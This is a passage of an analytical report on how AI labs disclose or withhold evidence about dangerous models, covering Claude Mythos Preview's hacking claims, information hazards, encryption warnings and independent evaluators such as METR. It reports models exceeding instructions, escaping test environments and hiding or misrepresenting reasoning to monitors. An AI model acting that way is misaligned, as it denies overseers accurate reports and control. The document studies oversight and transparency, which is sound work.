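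Attackers may learn from evidence of a real hazard, so an honest lab has a reason to withhold it, just as biologists once published the discovery of a new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence. A lab that exaggerates can give the same excuse. Silence is also harder to interpret here than in the case Verrecchia described, where all sellers faced the same cost of disclosure and the silent ones were the weaker ones. A lab's evidence may be most hazardous to publish when its model is most dangerous, so the silent labs may include those with the strongest grounds for alarm as well as those with the weakest.

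Dye's problem arises because outsiders seldom know which tests a lab has run. To them, a lab that measured an embarrassing rate of false alarms and said nothing looks the same as one that never measured it. A lab could fix this with little effort by listing its tests, even if it withholds the results. A reporting standard such as STREAM, which sets out what labs should report about tests of dangerous capabilities, would also make omissions easier to spot.

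Hazard is a weak excuse for withholding evidence of unreliability, such as how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions. A lab that withholds a model because it is unreliable is admitting a fault, and may want to hide how bad the fault is. A sceptical reader could reasonably suspect that the failures were more frequent than "occasionally" suggests, though OpenAI may have seen no need to report on a cancelled product.

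### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much outsiders can learn from evidence they can check. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose an outsider starts with a 0.3 probability that a lab's claim about a dangerous capability is true. If it is true, the lab will announce it with probability 0.9. If it is false, the lab will announce it anyway with probability 0.5, whether for publicity or by mistake. After the announcement, the probability that the claim is true is:

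(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44

The outsider should take the claim more seriously than before, but it is still more likely to be false than true. Now suppose the lab publishes evidence that experts can check, and that a lab with a false claim could produce such evidence only with probability 0.05:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89

The outsider started with the same prior of 0.3 in both cases. A lab with a true claim was 1.8 times as likely as a lab with a false one to make the bare announcement, and 18 times as likely to produce the checkable evidence. A long document therefore adds little unless an exaggerating lab would have struggled to produce it.

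The second calculation assumes that honest labs can publish their evidence safely. Suppose instead that half of the honest announcements come without evidence, for fear of helping attackers. A true claim then produces a bare announcement with probability 0.45. If a false claim does so with the same probability, an outsider learns nothing from the bare announcement, and belief stays at 0.3. If honest labs became more open and this probability fell to 0.1 for true claims, belief after a bare announcement would fall to about 0.09. Openness by some honest labs thus makes outsiders less likely to believe exaggerators who publish no evidence. It also makes them less likely to believe an honest lab that really can't publish, which is a serious drawback of this view.

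### How false alarms weaken later warnings

The same calculation shows how exaggeration harms people who had no part in it. If the public decides that labs announce false claims with probability 0.8, the next warning without evidence raises the public's belief from 0.3 to only about 0.33, even if the warning is true. Checkable evidence would still raise it to 0.89 if it remained as hard to fake.

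Warnings can lose their force even when nobody proves an earlier one false. Newport repeats a joke by the AI commentator Mo Bitar, who compared Anthropic's launches to Apple's yearly iPhone launches, except that the product is "existential dread". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* reviews Anthropic's earlier warnings about AI-assisted hacking and lost jobs, as well as OpenAI's marketing in 2019. Neither article shows that the earlier warnings were false, but readers were tired of warnings they couldn't check.

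Newport's advice to discount such claims applies to AI companies in general, so one lab's exaggeration can make people doubt another lab's true warning. Concern for its own reputation may not restrain the exaggerating lab enough, because it gets all the publicity while other labs share the loss of trust.

A true warning can look like a false alarm afterwards if the precautions work. Evidence published at the time lets people check whether the warning was justified.

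### The criticisms of the Mythos evidence

Critics began examining the Mythos Preview documents within days. They were right about many of the gaps, but some drew conclusions that the documents contradict.

#### The missing list

flyingpenguin complained that the system card's cyber section contained no list of flaws, no count and no breakdown by severity. All of this is correct. The section refers readers to the technical post, where Carlini and colleagues gave full details only of patched flaws. Protecting unpatched software is a good reason to withhold names and locations, but a poor one for withholding totals. A count by severity and type wouldn't lead an attacker to any particular flaw, and Anthropic published totals by severity in May without apparent difficulty.

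Anthropic has since also published part of the list. Its coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) recorded 5,087 reports to 680 open-source projects and 629 known patches as of 2 November. It lists nearly a hundred flaws, including some in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the web server nginx, that anyone can look up in the CVE catalogue, the standard public register of software flaws. These flaws are weaker evidence about Mythos Preview in particular, because the dashboard also includes flaws found by other Claude models.

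Once Anthropic had published individual entries, outsiders could audit its totals. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's dashboard with the underlying ledger of findings. The dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to help compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough.

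#### "Thousands" of flaws

In its launch announcement, Anthropic claimed thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical. flyingpenguin noticed that the word "thousands" doesn't appear in the system card's cyber section, and inferred that Anthropic's researchers had declined to put their names to a number its publicists wanted. But Carlini and colleagues made the same claim in a technical post that lists its authors. They also explained that they had extrapolated the number of serious flaws from the 198 reports that contractors had reviewed, and that they couldn't be certain of it.

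A sample of 198 reviews is large enough to estimate a percentage quite well, though Tom's Hardware stressed that there were "just" 198. If Anthropic had picked the reports at random, the true rate of agreement on severity would probably be within about five points of the reported 89 percent. But reviewers saw the most severe findings first, so the sample may not represent the rest.

Later checks, including the May review, were less favorable on severity. Garrity compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. Maintainers may sometimes underrate flaws in their own code, but the critics were right to distrust the model's severity ratings. They had less reason to doubt that it had found a great many real flaws.

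#### The false-positive rate

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic hadn't given a false-positive rate, which would show how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. Schneier on Security called the published examples a "highlight reel" and noted that similar models which catch nearly every real bug also invent plausible flaws in patched code. The false-positive rate matters for judging the model's danger as well as its quality. If the model produces thousands of false alarms, an attacker needs the skill to sort through them, so it helps a novice less.

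The system card's cyber section has no false-positive rate. The technical post comes closest in its account of the video library FFmpeg, where Carlini and colleagues had not yet encountered a false positive because an automatic tool confirmed every memory error. That is little evidence about false positives for other kinds of flaw. The figures from the 198 reviews don't give the rate either, because they measure agreement about severity.

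Anthropic gave a fuller answer later, first in the May review and then on the dashboard. By November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from all its models, and Anthropic put the share that proved real at 94.2 percent. The result is impressive but doesn't quite answer Schneier's question, which was about the model's unfiltered output. The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, with priority for the most serious. In the April procedure, the model had also filtered out weak reports before any person saw them. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, and says the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact.

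Some maintainers had a worse experience. Garrity recalls that Daniel Stenberg, of the data-transfer tool curl, received five findings and confirmed only one as a vulnerability, while three were false and one was an ordinary bug. Garrity also questioned Anthropic's rate because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is too harsh because fixes take time. The 245 withdrawals were about 9 percent of the ledger's 2,736 entries, which is not alarming even if every one was a mistake.

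Anthropic could answer Schneier directly by running the model on code whose known flaws have been fixed and publishing how often it still reports those flaws. An attacker would gain almost nothing from that number.

#### The Firefox test and rival tools

flyingpenguin's most damaging criticism concerns the 181 Firefox exploits, which came from 250 attempts, a success rate of 72.4 percent. Anthropic's system card discloses that almost every success relied on the same two bugs. When testers removed those two, the rate fell to 4.4 percent, by flyingpenguin's reading of the card. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what a compromised page can do, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. So 181 successes don't mean 181 different ways to break into Firefox, and none of them shows that the model could get through the browser's full defences.

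flyingpenguin went further and argued that the model's advantage amounted to mechanical follow-through on bugs that others had found. But that follow-through was what worried Anthropic. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that their greatest concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them. The card also reports that Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, against one for Opus 4.6, which did so unreliably.

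Critics also read too much into the other failures reported in the card. Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. From this, flyingpenguin concluded that the model cannot compromise well-maintained systems, though Carlini and colleagues reported full hijacks of ten fully patched programs. Tom's Hardware wrote that the model had failed to exploit any of the Linux flaws it found, but the technical post describes the model gaining full control of Linux machines from an ordinary user's account. Readers could correct both claims because Anthropic had published the details.

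Khlaaf also wanted a comparison with existing automated security tools. The technical post mentions flaws that such tools had missed, but doesn't compare their results with the model's on the same code and budget. The security company AISLE tested smaller public models instead. According to flyingpenguin, all eight models AISLE tested detected one of Anthropic's showcase bugs, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and one of them cost 11 cents per million tokens (the chunks of text by which labs charge). Mowshowitz replied that recognising a flaw is much easier once someone has pointed to it, and challenged sceptics to find new flaws of similar quality on a similar budget. That would be a fairer test of discovery. AISLE's test was still useful, and it was possible only because Anthropic had described the flaws.

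Experts still disagree about how far ahead Mythos Preview was. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* denies that it was better than other models at finding flaws, and calls Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported an improvement over earlier models, clearest in simulated multi-step attacks. Both could be right, because AISI mostly measured how well the model carries out attacks rather than how well it finds flaws.

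#### The marketing motive

Khlaaf argued that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while preventing experts from validating its claims. Tom's Hardware suspected that Anthropic wanted attention and lucrative contracts. In the illustrative calculation, a stronger marketing motive would raise the probability that a lab announces a false claim above 0.5, but it would have much less effect on the 0.05 probability that a lab with a false claim can produce evidence that survives checking. Mowshowitz believed Anthropic partly for this reason, arguing that a false claim would quickly backfire because so many bugs were on show and the biggest technology firms were involved.

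Candour can also hurt a lab's image. flyingpenguin based its sharpest attack on results that Anthropic had volunteered, while OpenAI's few sentences about GPT-6.1 Astra drew mostly approving comments. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results in a later Anthropic card depended on internal methods or settings that outsiders couldn't use, but also that Anthropic disclosed more about model comparisons than OpenAI or Google did in the cards it reviewed. A lab might conclude that saying less is safer. Schneier on Security therefore calls for mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, along with independent audits and funded access for researchers. If every lab had to publish its false-positive rate, labs with bad rates could no longer avoid embarrassment by keeping them private.

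## The case for publishing little

A lab that publishes too little today can publish more next month, but it can't take back a document that people have already copied. It also can't foresee every use of what it publishes. If someone misuses it, the victims may be hospital patients or bank customers who never agreed to run a risk so that a lab could convince its critics. People who favor publishing little think a lab should issue a short statement and accept being doubted.

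Even experts are slow to learn what people can do with a model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. A published transcript can likewise become more useful to attackers as the models available to them improve. Someone who couldn't copy Claude Mythos Preview's methods with the public models of April 2026 may succeed with a later one.

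Because publication is irreversible, a lab may do better to wait even when publishing now would do more good than harm on average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detailed account of a model would do 8 units of good by persuading people to take precautions, but has a 5 percent chance of also causing 100 units of harm. Publishing it now has an expected value of 8 − (0.05 × 100) = 3. If the lab waited three months, it would know whether the account was dangerous, but the good from publishing would fall to 6. It would then publish only a safe account, so waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. With the other numbers unchanged, publishing at once is better only if the chance of harm is below about 2 percent.

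The answer changes if defenders need the evidence now and it would be useless in three months. Waiting then has no value, and the lab should publish now if the chance of harm is below 8 percent. The lab may also learn nothing in those three months. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest when the evidence will still be useful later and the lab has some way to find out how dangerous it is.

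### Details, ideas and attention

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several ways true information can lead to harm, three of which apply to a lab's announcement. Suppose a lab withholds a model that can get past the login checks in a common type of business software.

The exact steps for getting past the checks, or code that carries them out, would be what Bostrom calls a data hazard, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. He calls a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail an idea hazard. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Similarly, if the lab announces only that its model can get past the checks, a skilled group that had thought this impossible may decide it is worth months of work.

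An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Researchers may have described a weakness years ago in a paper that few people read. Attackers have many possible approaches, and they would learn from the lab's warning about it where to start.

Deleting the code from a report removes the data hazard but leaves the idea and attention hazards. Someone who worried mainly about those two would want the lab to withhold the model without telling anyone. But Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

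An idea hazard also depends on how surprising the idea is. Shevlane and colleagues repeat the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. By contrast, few rivals or criminals in 2026 would be surprised to hear that a new model is better at hacking than the last one. They would learn much more from the announcement of a new kind of attack.

Bostrom catalogued hazards and deliberately left open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of information. His categories help a lab work out what a disclosure might give away, but they don't establish that saying nothing is better.

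### The hazards of reporting test results

Shevlane and colleagues, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, looked at the risks of testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting the results. One risk is that a bad actor could learn elicitation methods from a report and use them on a similar model.

Some advise particular caution about publishing a technique that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop. By that standard, Anthropic revealed little when it described the one-paragraph prompt it gave Mythos Preview to find flaws, since a competent attacker would probably have tried something similar.

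Competitors can also learn from a report that they are behind. A model that scores well on dangerous tasks is often more capable in general, so a rival that sees the scores may rush out its own model and spend less time on safety. This risk is real but hard for outsiders to assess, because a lab also has commercial reasons to hide how far ahead or behind it is.

Publishing can spoil the tests. If the questions appear online, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass without being any safer. A developer might also train on them deliberately to get through an audit, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Someone else could use a published set of dangerous tasks to train a model to perform them. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private, but a lab can do that and still publish its scores.

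One proposal for limiting competitive pressure is that a lab would tell other labs when a model had passed certain thresholds of dangerous capability, and would share more only once it deployed the model. The lab could set the thresholds high so that its reports revealed little about its progress below them. A rival would learn that the model had passed a threshold but not by how much, and an attacker would learn no technique.

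If a lab used the same method to inform the public, its report would reach only the second rung of the ladder of disclosure. If the lab never deployed the model, readers would wait indefinitely for the rest of the evidence. Shevlane and colleagues offered the method only as an illustration of reporting between developers, and they also recommended that labs consider reporting test results to outsiders.

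Under the same policy, labs would promptly report unexpected or important alignment problems, where a model doesn't behave as its makers intend. A lab would normally describe the model's training only in outline, but would add detail if a training method was causing the problem. OpenAI may have told other labs more about GPT-6.1 Astra than it told the public. But if such results are safe enough to give to competitors, it is hard to see why the public couldn't have had a summary.

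### What safety frameworks let labs leave out

Many leading labs have published safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and have reserved the right to withhold some information. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to publish test results for major deployments, but allowed itself to redact or summarise them where necessary, for example to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic promised in the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to publish key information about tests and deployment, excluding sensitive details.

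Neither company listed in advance what it would remove. OpenAI's wording explicitly covers commercial secrets as well as dangerous ones, and "sensitive" could describe instructions for an attack, a trade secret or an embarrassing result. The term "information hazard" is no narrower, since Bostrom's typology includes hazards to intellectual property and an "embarrassment hazard". A lab could apply the term to almost any awkward finding.

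*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar looseness in other commitments. It scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including pausing development, which made it hard for outsiders to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its word.

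Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be sensible when the technology is so uncertain. A lab can't list every dangerous detail before it has seen the model, but it could name categories in advance, such as working exploits and the locations of unpatched flaws, and label each deletion with its category. If a report then lacked a false-positive rate, which fits neither category, readers would know it was missing for some other reason.

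### The encryption warnings of December 2026

In early December 2026, American officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of discoveries they would not describe. Much of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Governments were already planning to replace them with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such machines.

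Rumours had been spreading for two weeks. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that they included false claims that RSA had been broken. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells".

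On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. One described a theoretical quantum attack. Cryptographers could read the paper and explain that the attack was no practical threat, because it would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

Two days later, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA listed several methods to remove without saying that anyone had broken them, and that it was unclear whether the warning concerned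 Anthropic's papers.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cleared up that last point the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" but wouldn't name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Then, on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models. The labs said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

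#### Whose word the public had

Officials and labs thus asked people to believe that the weaknesses were real, that they put nobody in immediate danger, and that the post-quantum standards did not share them. The public had to rely on the word of security agencies and the companies that made the discoveries. The British confirmation was less independent than it first appeared, because Whitehouse's agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Separate discoveries by two competing labs would be better corroboration, but outsiders had only the labs' word that the discoveries were separate. The labs offered no public proof of the kind Google gave when it withheld its quantum circuits for attacking encryption.

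The companies' own plans are more persuasive. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were moving their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. The move is expensive and disruptive, so they would have little reason to make it if they thought the problem was trivial. Outsiders can also check later whether the companies followed through.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several specialists' attempts to fill in the missing information. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the change a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

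Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had flagged and inferred that the secret might be a non-quantum attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", though he noted that cryptographers use this word differently from most people.

Some readers took the warnings to mean more than officials had said. Tangermann's (2026) headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributed a claim to the NSA that it had not made. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the mixed messages made it hard even for cybersecurity experts to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

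#### Whether silence was justified

The encryption weaknesses are close to the best possible case for publishing little. They are in the mathematics, so no software maker can fix them with a quick patch, and replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Good replacements already exist. Officials had already been telling people to adopt them, and a company can follow that advice without knowing how an attack works.

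Operators may need to know which algorithms to replace first, but they had to guess whether replacing RSA was as urgent as replacing elliptic curves. Soghoian feared that people would rush the change, without the years of planning that went into fixing date errors in old software before 2000, and that important systems would fail. The secrecy may also have hindered ordinary operators more than skilled attackers. If Valsorda guessed correctly from the NSA's list, a foreign intelligence service could have done the same.

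Officials could have avoided some of the confusion by saying on the first day that the private discoveries had nothing to do with Anthropic's papers, as Whitehouse did a day later. Telling the public which discovery a statement concerns gives attackers almost no useful information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets America's civilian encryption standards, made a similar mistake on 3 December. It expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research, but Soghoian points out that it didn't appear to address the private disclosures.

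More detail might not have calmed the markets, and confirming an attack on a named algorithm could have caused a worse panic. But it would have helped experts outside government explain the danger. Soghoian understood that the people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, but he wanted cryptographers to be briefed and free to discuss what they learned. He also wanted the government to speak through NIST rather than the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

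The secrecy soon extended to research. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the labs' AI cryptography work, and had proposed that researchers obtain security clearances and give it a "first look" at future findings. Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. The labs cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, withholding the methods can only delay adversaries, and the value of the delay depends on how much encryption people replace before someone else finds the same weaknesses.

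### Anonymous accounts of unreleased models

A week before the encryption warnings, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, on models the public knew even less about. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

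The companies responded without giving test results. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

So many sources make it unlikely that the concern was invented, and employees may know things that executives would rather not publish. But readers couldn't tell how many of the sources had seen the tests and how many were repeating what colleagues had told them. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, the public had no failure rates to show how serious the problem was.

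There was much better public evidence for the claim that the models are powerful. Mills cited an Anthropic mathematician's use of an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Mathematicians can check the proof without having the model, and criminals can learn little from it. The proof is excellent evidence of the model's ability, but not of whether it obeys instructions.

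The companies could have published how often their internal models escaped a test environment or misled a monitor. They would have good reason to keep some of the transcripts private. Unlike a failure rate, a collection of false explanations that had fooled the monitors could end up in the training data of later models and spoil the tests that Shevlane and colleagues wanted to protect.

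## The case for full access by independent reviewers and a summary for the public

A lab can show an outside reviewer the transcripts it would be unwise to publish. If OpenAI had let reviewers read GPT-6.1 Astra's test transcripts, the reviewers could have told the public how often the model lied and how much the lies mattered, while the transcripts stayed inside the company. Most people couldn't judge the raw evidence anyway, and a lab can vet the few who could.

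Other industries already work this way. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that America's nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and that bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. Depositors don't expect a bank to publish its loan files, because they can rely on examiners who have read them.

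A reviewer can also discover what the lab left out. People who read a system card don't know what other tests the lab ran, which is one reason omissions from the card are hard to interpret. A reviewer inside the company can read the logs, question the staff and try something the lab never tried.

### From access to publication

The lab usually chooses the third-party evaluator, the outside body that tests its model or reviews its evidence. The two then agree on what the evaluator may see, how it must protect secrets and what it may publish. The lab may also promise not to sue over good-faith testing.

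*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only prompt the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and substantial information about how the lab built and tested it. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to train the model further. To check a claim about misuse, an evaluator also needs a version without the usual safeguards, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

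In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the lab's offices and have much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Anthropic has begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and publish "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six METR staff can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

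Once the evaluator has given the lab its full findings, Charnock and colleagues see four options for the public:

- **Nothing.** The public never learns that a review took place. The lab may fix whatever the evaluator found, but nobody outside can hold it to that.
- **The bare fact of a review.** The evaluator names the lab and gives the purpose and dates, without findings. People may wrongly take this as a sign that all was well.
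- **A summary.** The evaluator publishes its main findings and recommendations, along with the access it had and the limits of its work.
- **A detailed report.** The evaluator adds its methods, evidence and reasoning, so readers can tell a well-supported conclusion from a tentative one.

Unless a public summary states what access the reviewers had and the limits of their review, readers have little basis for trusting it. An evaluator who spent three days prompting a model and one who spent two months reading internal logs might reach the same conclusion, but the second evaluator's conclusion deserves more confidence.

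Charnock and colleagues would go beyond a summary and have evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The lab could correct factual errors and request narrow redactions, but the evaluator would control the text and tell readers whether any redaction mattered to its conclusions. They borrow part of this from a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which would let a lab redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

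One proposal is for the evaluator to take serious problems that the lab won't fix to the company's board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body with a largely unredacted report. The public summary would then not be the only way to put pressure on the lab.

### What a reviewer's word is worth

The earlier calculation started from a 0.3 probability that a lab's claim was true. A bare announcement raised it to 0.44, and evidence that experts could check raised it to 0.89. Suppose instead that the lab publishes nothing but lets in a reviewer, who endorses true claims 90 percent of the time and false ones 10 percent of the time. These numbers are also invented. After an endorsement, the probability is:

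(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The public gets most of the benefit of checkable evidence, and attackers get no details.

The result depends on the public also hearing about unfavourable reviews. Suppose a lab can hire three reviewers in secret and publish only an endorsement. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, at least one will endorse a false claim 27 percent of the time, so an endorsement raises the public's belief in the claim to only about 0.61. The lab could prevent the suspicion that it hid unfavourable reviews by announcing each review before it begins.

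Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the lab block the findings but requires it to disclose that a review took place. Readers should then treat a blocked report as strong evidence against the lab's claim. If the lab blocks every unfavourable report and no others, belief in its claim should fall to about 0.05. A lab that publishes little of its own evidence can argue that the details are dangerous, but that excuse is much weaker for blocking a reviewer's verdict, because a verdict without details is hardly ever dangerous.

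### Reviews in practice

#### The AI Security Institute and Mythos Preview

AISI, which the British government funds, published its own account of Claude Mythos Preview after Anthropic gave it early access. Readers learned that the test targets had almost no defences, so a well-defended bank could discount the model's high scores. They also learned how the model compared with its predecessors, without learning how to break into anything. They still had to trust AISI's scores, but AISI had no model to sell.

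#### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic periodically publishes reports on catastrophic risks from its models, with some passages removed. In 2025 it gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of a pilot report. METR asked for more evidence and received it in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR (2025) judged that the redactions were "justified on balance". Readers couldn't see the missing passages, but an outside reviewer had read them and agreed that Anthropic's stated reasons for removing them were good.

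Anthropic later made this part of its procedure. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report for Mythos Preview, allows text to be removed if it might increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Anthropic said it would ask every reviewer who saw the full text to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Footnotes mark some of the gaps, and one gives intellectual property as the reason, so readers can tell that Anthropic removed that passage to protect its business rather than to prevent misuse.

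When METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to show where its conclusions drew on this private evidence, so readers know which parts they can't check.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review of the August report or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that altered no conclusions. But the reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check its facts.

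METR had much more access for a larger study, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, spent over eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

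METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

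The public thus got a verdict without much of the reasoning behind it, but knew that something was missing. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which several companies took part, was less clear about omissions. METR noted redactions explicitly only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any such note. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement about which redactions mattered.

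METR's access to private figures also exposed a misleading public statement. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. However, Anthropic also wrote in the private version that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

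METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to that threshold. Only someone with access to the private version could have caught the difference, and METR could report it without publishing anything that would help a rival build a better model.

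These reviews focus more on risk than on any single decision to withhold a model, but they show that outsiders can examine models the public may never use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered an internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5.

#### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, published an unusually clear account of how it reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave it access on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio published its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) on 2 December.

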